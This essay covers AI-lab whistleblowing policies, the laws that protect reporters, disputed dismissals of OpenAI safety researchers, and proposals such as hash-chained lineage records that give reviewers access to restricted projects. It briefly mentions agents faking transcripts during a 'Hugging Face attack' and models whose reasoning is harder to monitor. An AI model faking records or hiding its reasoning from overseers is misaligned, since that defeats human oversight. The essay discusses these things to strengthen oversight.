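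Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three ways for staff to raise concerns: an emergency alert system for incidents involving harmful use of the company's services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports people who report problems at AI companies, analysed the policy behind the anonymous channel and found that Anthropic uses an outside reporting tool, NAVEX. The channel also appears to be open to research partners and evaluation organisations.

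Reports through that channel go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Earlier versions of the scaling policy committed the company to track and investigate reports, to have the officer update the board on substantial cases, and to create a route to the board for complaints about the officer. This gives staff a named official who understands the safety rules. But the channel covers only violations of the scaling policy, and AIWI notes that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. The engineer with the missing jobs would need to know whether the scaling policy requires that project to be monitored, which may depend on how capable the restricted model is.

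When an engineer reports a concern about the custodian of a restricted project, the investigator needs to see the project's records. A lawyer may have the authority to demand them but not know what to look for in a training log. A researcher who knows what to look for could help, but the company would have to give another person access to the project. It is easiest to ask the custodian for an explanation, but if the investigator does nothing more, the company's response to the complaint will rest entirely on the custodian's own account.

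The engineer may not learn much from the outcome either. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give any covered employee who reports through their anonymous channel a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. The EU directive requires a company to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A company could meet either rule by saying that it had investigated and found the monitoring adequate. It could hardly send the engineer the evidence without also giving them access to the project.

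An internal policy is also a fairly weak guarantee. AIWI warns that such a policy doesn't ordinarily give employees rights they can enforce in court, and that most US technology workers have contracts that let the company dismiss them at any time. The group cites research finding that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't establish that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator, because the comparison depends on how many people report each way. If 95% of all reporters start inside the company, a 90% share of the retaliation cases would mean that they face a lower risk than people who report outside.

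There is little good evidence on whether staff know about these channels. AIWI, which campaigns for better whistleblowing policies, says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' policies, but "many" could mean a fifth of staff or four-fifths. Its founder, Karl Koch, wants developers to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them. Transformer reported that OpenAI had not yet committed to doing so. Those numbers would need careful interpretation, because a company with no reports might have no problems or might have frightened its staff into silence.

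### Legal protection in California, Europe and New York

SB 53 has protected some AI workers since 1 January 2026. Before then, as Bullock and Arnold explain, California's main whistleblower law protected reports of lawbreaking but not of dangers that broke no law. They give the example of a company whose tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company misrepresents the test results and releases the model with safeguards that employees think are easy to get around. An employee who told the government might have had no legal recourse if fired, because it was highly uncertain whether the company had broken the law.

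SB 53 covers that employee if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. SB 53 also covers reports that a developer has violated the law itself. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks, so breaching a framework can now be a violation that an employee may report.

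If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees who can't see the company's internal records, because the company must produce the evidence about its motives.

The main weakness of SB 53's new protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, defined employees more broadly, according to Transformer. A safety evaluator would ordinarily qualify under SB 53, but the engineer who noticed the missing jobs might not. The older California law covers the engineer, but only for reports of lawbreaking, and it doesn't stop employers from acting against staff who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. These gaps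 matter more in a company with many internal barriers, where someone outside the safety team may be the only person able to notice a problem.

In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. They can report inside the company or go directly to the authorities. They can go public if earlier reports produced no proper response, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. Once someone shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that the two were unrelated. But EU countries apply the directive through their own laws, so it may give little help to a researcher employed in San Francisco.

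New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets safety duties for developers but contained no whistleblower protections when the governor signed it in December 2025. Workers in the state instead rely on section 740 of its general labour law, which isn't limited to safety staff. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and of violations that an employee reasonably believes have taken place. Those will include violations of the RAISE Act once it is in force.

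The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create similar protection across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025 with three other Republicans and three Democrats, and two representatives introduced a version in the House. The bill would protect people who report dangers to the public or security weaknesses that could let someone steal a model's weights. It would also make any contract that waives these rights unenforceable. Bullock and Arnold thought in June 2025 that it was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. There is no sign that Congress has passed it, and if it doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

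| Law | People it protects | What they may report | Who may receive the report | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or violations of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Since 1 January 2026 |
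| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff, applicants | Violations of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Since 2 August 2026 |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific public danger | A supervisor or a public body | In its current form since 2022 |
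| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees | Lawbreaking, security weaknesses, or a substantial and specific danger | Government officials or people inside the company | A bill |

Developers now invite outside safety assessors into their offices, and an employee may talk to one every day. None of these laws generally protects an employee who takes a concern to an assessor, though the EU directive might if the circumstances justified telling the public.

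### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Much of this legislation followed a dispute in May 2024, when it became public that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign very broad agreements. In a letter to Sam Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan described clauses that barred former staff from criticising the company for life and stripped them of all the equity they had earned if they did. According to Bullock and Arnold, the clauses would have covered even criticism based on public facts, so they went well beyond protecting secrets.

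OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the provisions. Altman's role is in dispute. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* summarises a sworn statement that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, gave in support of Musk's lawsuit. Markov said that Altman at first denied knowing about the agreements, but that documents with Altman's signature later emerged. He concluded that Altman had lied to employees. The signature shows that Altman approved the documents, but he could have signed them without reading every clause.

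In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. According to TechRepublic, they wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, stop retaliating against people who speak out, and support open criticism while protecting trade secrets. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company, regulators or independent organisations. SB 53 later required large developers to set up an anonymous channel, but only inside the company.

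The letter contained few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that the signatories' agreements may have stopped them from saying more. The only specific complaint in the accompanying newspaper story came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped organise the group. He said some staff thought that Microsoft had put a new GPT-4 model into Bing before testing it properly. This was the test in India, which Microsoft at first denied and later confirmed. Kokotajlo's complaint was second-hand but correct, which is a good argument for protecting people who have only part of the story, even though not every second-hand complaint is reliable.

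That summer, OpenAI staff complained to the SEC that the company's confidentiality agreements were illegally restrictive. In August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that he feared the agreements were stopping employees from making legally protected reports to regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such reports, and published its whistleblowing policy a few months later. Anthropic had also used agreements that restricted criticism. One of its founders said the company would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns, and Anthropic later added a similar promise to its scaling policy.

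### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the memo to the board

OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on the company's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it wasn't clear what the company thought the two had leaked.

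Aschenbrenner later gave his own account, which Zvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo about the company's security and shared it with the board after a major cybersecurity incident. He says OpenAI reprimanded him for sharing it, looked for a reason to dismiss him, and told him explicitly that it wouldn't have fired him without the memo. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* adds that, by his account, the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal.

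The two sides disagree about the motive and about whether the document was confidential. Aschenbrenner says it contained only information that was already public and that colleagues shared such documents all the time. If so, OpenAI may have enforced a rule against him that it ignored for others. That would be hard to show without the company's own records of how it handled similar documents.

His memo was about protecting OpenAI's secrets better, not sharing more of them, and other staff had raised the same worry. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* relays an NDTV report, citing five people, that employees had warned managers and the board before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Anyone with access to the company's source code could view technical details of many projects unrelated to their work, and employees feared that a foreign government could obtain them. OpenAI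 says its most sensitive work was in separate, tightly controlled repositories. The company later tightened its internal controls, but these accounts do not establish that the warnings were the reason.

### The dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had "parted ways" with three safety researchers. Its reporter soon named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Common Dreams' account of the story, an OpenAI spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". People familiar with the matter said the company accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

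The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is a later Wall Street Journal article, which appears in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak co-led a paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. Wang was one of its authors. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer intermediate steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal.

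On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he too worried about an industry race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source of the story. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. About a week later, the company summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

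Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their Signal chats. Balesni had shared his August proposal with Greenblatt, but says he first removed the company's secrets and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. He had also discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story, he was told in his final call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking and called the stated reasons a pretext.

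Korbak was the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He had argued inside OpenAI that METR wouldn't get enough access. He used Signal and OpenAI's Slack to communicate with Greenblatt, whom METR had contracted for the inquiry. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. He and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages, which Signal deletes after a set time. Korbak calls that ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley.

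**Wang** had publicly called for slower AI development. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting work and still hadn't removed it nearly a year after she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September, told the executive and didn't share the contents with anyone.

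OpenAI says it dismissed all three for violating clear policies on handling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said Signal wasn't an approved channel, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. A spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, which leaves its actual objection unclear. The company later described a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details in public, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling* says OpenAI didn't directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had broken.

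The published accounts agree that all three worked on safety and that Korbak had an official role in the outside inquiry. They also agree that at least some of the three used Signal with Greenblatt and had disappearing messages turned on, and that OpenAI dismissed all three after an investigation that began with a leak. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being a source of confidential information for The Information. OpenAI has publicly accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, which is a broader charge than leaking to a newspaper because it could cover breaking a rule about approved channels without revealing a secret to anyone.

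OpenAI had good reason to take insider threats seriously. On 13 October, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. UA.News reports that, according to court filings, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' trips to Saudi Arabia. The case has no known connection with the three researchers, but it makes it more plausible that a nervous security team would treat disappearing messages as a warning sign. Balesni said part of him wished the explanation was a badly run investigation, paranoia and a lack of sleep after a difficult summer.

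### The effect on their former colleagues

In an open letter, the three wrote that the dismissals, and how OpenAI talked about them, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their view that staff are "now unclear on where they stand". Korbak later said colleagues had told them they were afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees wouldn't tell auditors what was really going on.

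Nearly all of this evidence comes from the people OpenAI dismissed, who are unlikely to hear from colleagues who think the company was right. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. OpenAI shared an internal memo in which a research leader said the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including their call to keep models monitorable, and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". But employees could become more cautious even without believing that OpenAI retaliated. Korbak's job was to work with the investigators, and if he could lose it over how he communicated with them, others may say as little as possible until they know which rule he broke.

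CBS News reports in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) that OpenAI publicly defended the firings on 9 October, the day after the three researchers posted their letter. Naming the broken rules, without repeating secrets, might have done more to reassure staff. Korbak has called for developers to write clear rules on how employees may deal with auditors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi argues that the dismissals could make staff more reluctant to talk to the assessors OpenAI invited in November, whose agreements already limit those conversations.

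### Congress, the courts and the missing report

Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, said on the day of the first report that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to fire people who share safety information. The letter set a deadline of 13 November. No reply from OpenAI appears to have become public, and there is no sign that the researchers have sued.

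The letter also cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI didn't mention this in its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. If the report is accurate, the employees knew enough to identify the problem and reached people who could fix it. A right to report wouldn't have helped them much if the executives had already decided that speed mattered more.

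Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and will gain subpoena power, a stronger tool than letters, when Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026) in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. On 16 November, California's attorney general also sued OpenAI over its testing practices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI called the suit unfair, and nothing published so far connects it with the dismissals.

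If the researchers sued under SB 53, they would first have to show that they had made a protected report. As safety staff, they could probably argue that the law covers them. Their conversations with Greenblatt and METR wouldn't qualify, because the law doesn't cover reports to outside assessors. Balesni's discussions with a senior executive and a board member might qualify, but only if he had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI's activities posed a specific and substantial danger, or that it was violating the law. A proposal that the whole industry should avoid certain designs might be too general. Korbak's warning that METR would get too little access has a similar weakness. They might have a case under other employment laws, but SB 53 doesn't obviously protect the activities that the three say they lost their jobs over.

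The report of OpenAI's security investigation, or whatever record the investigators made instead, is the document most likely to settle the dispute. It should identify what information each researcher allegedly mishandled, who received it and when, and which written rule that broke. If it shows that one of them sent Greenblatt confidential details of a model's architecture without permission, OpenAI's account of that dismissal would be much stronger. If it lists only an unapproved app and conversations that managers had authorised, the researchers' claim of a pretext would be much more plausible. The answer may differ among the three researchers.

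A reader of that report would also need to see the authorisation that Balesni says he received, because whether a message is a breach or part of someone's job depends on what the company had allowed. Some of the Signal messages may be permanently lost, which would make it harder for OpenAI to prove a leak and for the researchers to disprove one.

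## Ways to protect secrets and still let reviewers see

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed disagree about what the researchers could share and with whom. Clear rules and a dependable record of who read what would have made that dispute easier to settle. Five arrangements could let safety reviewers see more of a project's history without opening every project to every employee. Banks and the US military have long used versions of some of them, but most are still proposals for AI developers.

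| Arrangement | Who would run it | Known use by AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| A small review team admitted to every project | A board committee, or an executive who leads no project | None known. Anthropic's access for METR comes closest but excludes architecture |
| A lineage record that nobody can silently alter | The engineers who run the training systems, with an outsider holding a check value | None known |
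| A redaction log with a reason, an author and an appeal | The custodian writes it, and someone outside the project hears appeals | Partial. SB 53 requires reasons in some published documents, and Anthropic lets METR dispute redactions |
| Emergency access, audited afterwards | The security team grants it, and an auditor outside the project checks it | None known for safety reviewers |
| An unredacted copy for later inspection | A records office, with the board able to open the copy | SB 53 requires it for some published documents |

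### A review team admitted to every project

The company picks a few reviewers and gives them access to every restricted project from the day the project starts. They can then compare projects without persuading each custodian to let them in. Project leaders shouldn't choose the reviewers, because they would have a reason to prefer lenient ones.

Investment banks have a similar problem. Bankers who advise on a takeover know things that the bank's own traders could use to make illegal profits. Banks therefore put the advisers on the "private side" of an information barrier and the traders on the "public side". Compliance staff in a "control room" work across the barrier. Deal teams tell the compliance staff when the bank receives sensitive information about a company, and the staff then put the company on a watch list and monitor trading in its shares. Some banks also class certain senior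 managers as "above the wall", so they can learn secrets from the private side while supervising people on the public side.

US examiners checked these arrangements at 19 brokerage firms. SEC (2012) reported a significant amount of undocumented contact between people who held secrets and people who could profit from them. Senior managers were a particular weakness. According to a summary by the law firm Proskauer, some firms gave these managers secrets without recording it, monitoring them or restricting what they did next, even though many of them managed sales and trading. Financial Planning's *Broker-Dealers' Private Information Not Private Enough* adds that some firms already had the information but put off monitoring until they had decided whether it was important.

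The examiners also found that firms had generally dealt with concerns from a 1990 review, according to an extract in *Protecting Firm and Client Information* (2020), from the brokerage industry's trade association, SIFMA. The firms had improved training, kept better records of whom they brought across the barrier and given compliance staff a larger part in compiling watch lists. These findings are good evidence that people who can see both sides need monitoring themselves. They are much weaker evidence that the barriers work, because the examiners judged procedures and didn't measure how much insider trading the barriers prevented.

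Some banks give their compliance staff direct access to the systems that track deals, while at others the staff rely on updates from the deal team. An AI developer would face the same choice. A review team that depends on updates from project leaders would have little advantage over an advisory group that reads summaries.

The US military's special access programmes are closer to AI developers' restricted projects, because each has its own access list. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) requires the officials in charge to maintain dedicated staff for security, audit and compliance. Each year, the Deputy Secretary of Defense also approves a list of posts whose holders can enter every programme. Because the access belongs to the post, a new holder doesn't have to negotiate for it.

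The instruction's previous edition, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5205.11* (2013), had a rule that eligible staff with audit, investigative or oversight duties "must be deemed" to have a need to know, although an official still decided whether they needed access to a particular programme. AI developers could usefully copy this rule for safety reviewers. The custodian of a record would then have to explain a refusal, instead of the reviewer having to prove that the record mattered before reading it.

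Narrower access suits some kinds of oversight. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), a central office arranges for auditors and polygraph examiners to get the information their task requires without detailed briefings. That is probably enough for an auditor checking invoices, but a safety reviewer often needs more because the dangerous fact may be unrelated to the original task, as Segrè's visit to Oak Ridge showed.

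Inspectors general, who investigate government departments from within, have protected authority. Nothing in a Pentagon security manual listed by GlobalSpec may impair the work of the department's inspector general. Congress oversees the programmes from outside. Members of its defence committees have access to most of them, but access to the most secret, called "waived" programmes, is ordinarily limited to each committee's chair, senior opposition member, staff directors and one security manager. If they don't understand a technical problem, they need the Pentagon's permission to bring in a colleague who does.

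The public can't easily judge how well this oversight works. The Black Vault's *Evaluation of Special Access Programs Industrial Security Program* is about an inspector general's study of whether security inspections protected contractors' secrets. The study was classified, and the Black Vault website obtained only a redacted copy.

Oversight failed in the President's Surveillance Program, under which the US government monitored Americans without warrants after the attacks of September 2001. EPIC's *Inspector Generals Release Report on President's Surveillance Program* (2009) reports that inspectors found a lack of effective oversight had contributed to the programme's ineffectiveness. EPIC, a privacy group, had sued for the programme's legal opinions, so it wasn't neutral. The Justice Department's inspector general also criticised the department for relying on a single lawyer for the first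 legal assessment, and found that the lack of any check on his work had contributed to factual errors. This is a good argument for admitting more than one reviewer to a secret project, but it doesn't test the Pentagon's current rules, which came much later.

An AI developer's review team could also fail because it has too much to read, as six people covering twenty projects would, or because nobody tells it that a project exists. The Pentagon addresses the second problem by keeping one central record of who has access to what, and by giving Congress 30 days' notice before it creates a new top-level group of programmes. A developer could likewise refuse to set up a restricted project's access list unless it includes the review team.

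### An illustration: the security cost of six more reviewers

Every extra reader is also another person who might leak. Suppose, as a guess, that each person with access independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking in a given year. The chance that at least one of *n* people leaks is then 1 − 0.995^*n*. Adding six reviewers to a group of ten raises that chance from 4.9% to 7.7%, while adding six to a group of 200 raises it only from 63.3% to 64.4%.

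The reviewers add about 0.03 expected leaks a year in both groups, but in the larger group the secret would probably have leaked even without them. The security objection to admitting reviewers is therefore strongest for small projects and quite weak for projects that hundreds of employees can already access.

The formula also leaves out how much each person could give away. If a company has 20 separate projects of ten people each, one dishonest employee can expose only one project. If six reviewers have access to all 20, there is a yearly chance of about 3% that at least one of them exposes everything.

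Real leaks aren't independent either. An unpopular decision can anger a whole team, and an attacker who tricks one employee will try the same trick on others. Suppose each person's risk is 4.1% in a bad year, which happens one year in ten, and 0.1% in other years. The average is still 0.5%. For the ten-person project, the long-run yearly chance of a leak falls slightly, to 4.3% without the reviewers and 6.3% with them, because the leaks cluster in the same years. But in a bad year, the chance is 34% without the reviewers and 49% with them.

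The reviewers' risk of leaking may also differ from everyone else's. Attackers might target them because they know so much, but the company could lower that risk by making them read records on supervised devices, which are company computers that stay in one room and block copying. Proskauer lists bans on remote log-ins and on downloads to removable storage among the banks' effective controls. The table again assumes independent leaks and uses invented rates to show how much these possibilities matter.

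| Yearly risk for each of the six reviewers | Chance of a leak, group of 10 | Chance of a leak, group of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewers admitted | 4.9% | 63.3% |
| 0.5%, the same as everyone else | 7.7% | 64.4% |
| 2%, because attackers target them | 15.7% | 67.5% |
| 0.1%, because they use supervised devices | 5.5% | 63.5% |

If supervision reduced the risk that much, admitting reviewers to even a small project would add little risk. A reduction that large is plausible for weights and long transcripts, which nobody can memorise, and for stolen passwords, which would be useless outside the room. It is much less plausible for architecture, which a reviewer can remember. Supervised devices also slow down reviews, and people who have to book a room to read old logs will probably read fewer of them.

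### A lineage record that nobody can silently alter

A developer can make changes to a model's recorded lineage detectable by using hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. Each new entry in the record includes the hash of the previous one:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

If someone rewrites entry 12, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 13. A person who controlled the whole record could recalculate every later hash, so the company also needs to send the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor or an assessor like METR, perhaps once a day. The outsider can't read the entries from the hash, but the company should add random text to short, predictable entries so nobody can work them out by testing guesses.

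This would also make it harder to remove entries unnoticed. The custodian could withhold the text of entry 12 but leave its hash in place, so reviewers would know that text was missing.

A record like this can prove that nobody changed an entry afterwards, but not that the entry was true. For example, a chain of hashes would have preserved the transcripts that agents faked during the Hugging Face attack. The record would also lack any intervention that an engineer mentioned only in a chat channel. Training software could write some entries automatically and block any run that lacks one. Reviewers could then compare the computing time in the record with the time the company's machines were busy. A large difference would suggest that some runs were missing.

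Records also have to be kept after the work they cover ends. Banks let outsiders read deal documents in virtual data rooms, which log who opened each file. The examiners were concerned that some firms didn't keep those logs after the deal closed, when an investigator would be most likely to want them. Similarly, an AI developer that deleted a model's training history after release would leave anyone reviewing its successor without records they might need.

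### A redaction log with a reason, an author and an appeal

A custodian would record the location and type of any material they remove or reword, their reason and their name. A reviewer who thinks the missing material matters could appeal to someone outside the project who has permission to read the original. That person could restore the text, ask for a better paraphrase or uphold the redaction, ideally within a few days.

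The appeal matters because a stated reason can be wrong, as it was when an Army censor mistook the Feynmans' shopping list for a code. Anthropic and METR settled their 2025 disagreement over a redaction in roughly this way. The log will be much less useful if custodians write "trade secret" beside every entry, or if appeals go to the executive who wants the project approved.

California already requires part of this. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer may redact documents it publishes to comply with the law's transparency rules. The redactions must be necessary for at least one of these purposes:

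- protecting the developer's trade secrets
- protecting its cybersecurity
- protecting public safety
- protecting US national security
- complying with federal or state law.

The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction in any published version", as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

The redaction rule covers safety frameworks and the transparency reports that accompany new models. It doesn't cover the project record that a company's own reviewers use, and it covers a risk report only if the developer publishes it to comply with the law. It doesn't require the developer to name who made a redaction, and it gives readers no way to appeal. The exception for descriptions that would reveal a secret is reasonable, but the developer is the first to judge how much it can safely describe. Still, the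 rule discourages unmarked redactions, and a company that has to write reasons for the public could fairly easily write them for its own reviewers too.

US law on special access programmes has a stricter rule that would suit AI developers. The defence secretary can leave information out of a report to Congress if including it would harm national security, but must then give it, along with the reason for withholding it, to the chair and the senior minority-party member of each defence committee. A developer could similarly send everything a custodian removes to two named readers, at least one of whom the project leader didn't choose. Those readers would see the pattern of removals across a file, which a reviewer appealing one redaction at a time might miss.

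### Emergency access, with an audit afterwards

Emergency access lets a reviewer open a restricted record immediately by giving a reason. The system alerts the custodian and logs everything the reviewer opens. An auditor later decides whether the reason was good enough. Hospitals often have a similar override for doctors who urgently need a patient's file. At OpenAI, emergency access could help staff check old incident logs within the 30 minutes they have to judge a serious security alert.

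The nearest model in the law on secret military work is the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, which covers another way for the Pentagon to restrict classified work. The department normally has to notify Congress's defence committees and wait 30 days before starting a programme under these measures. If waiting would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, the defence secretary can start immediately but must notify the committees within ten days and justify the decision. Because this exception lets the department restrict work sooner rather than giving reviewers faster access, it supports only the general idea of acting first and explaining to an outsider by a fixed deadline.

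The audit could easily become a formality. The bank examiners objected when compliance staff recorded that they had reviewed a suspicious trade but not why they had cleared it. An AI developer's auditor should likewise record why each use of emergency access was justified, and someone should check how often the auditor finds a use unjustified.

Reviewers might also be too afraid to use emergency access, particularly at OpenAI after the dispute over Jasmine Wang and an executive's email. A cautious reviewer would want the company to promise in writing not to punish honest mistakes about what counts as an emergency.

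Emergency access is riskier than the other arrangements if an attacker takes over a reviewer's account, because nobody approves the request first. A developer could limit the damage by limiting access to one project at a time, alerting a second person as soon as access begins, and excluding model weights, which a reviewer would rarely need to copy in an emergency.

### An unredacted copy for later inspection

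If a custodian removes something that later turns out to matter, investigators need the original. A records office could store it encrypted and require two people from different parts of the company to open it. The board should be able to order it opened without the project leader's consent. The office could also send a hash of each stored file to an outsider, so inspectors could tell whether anyone had altered the file.

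SB 53's redaction rule requires developers to keep whatever they cut from the published documents it covers for five years, but it doesn't specify who may inspect that text. California's attorney general enforces the law and could presumably demand the text in a lawsuit. If a developer cuts a sentence about an incident from a report, it must keep that sentence, but this rule doesn't require it to keep the logs the sentence was based on.

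A fixed retention period may not suit AI models. A Pentagon regulation, since replaced, required keeping certain records for the life of a special access programme and 12 months afterwards. A developer could similarly keep a model's records for as long as it uses that model or any model derived from it. It might then have to store some files for much longer than five years, but an old training record may be the only way to explain a behaviour that a new model has inherited.

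The archive would be an attractive target because it would hold the material that custodians considered too sensitive to share. The company could reduce this risk by keeping the archive offline and leaving out model weights. It would be harder to keep the archive useful after the people who understood it had left.

When the Pentagon closes a special access programme and archives the material, the security restrictions stay in place. The offices that oversee the programme keep their access and can admit other people when current work requires it. An AI developer with a similar office could answer a reviewer who finds strange behaviour in a new model and suspects it began in a project whose team broke up two years earlier.
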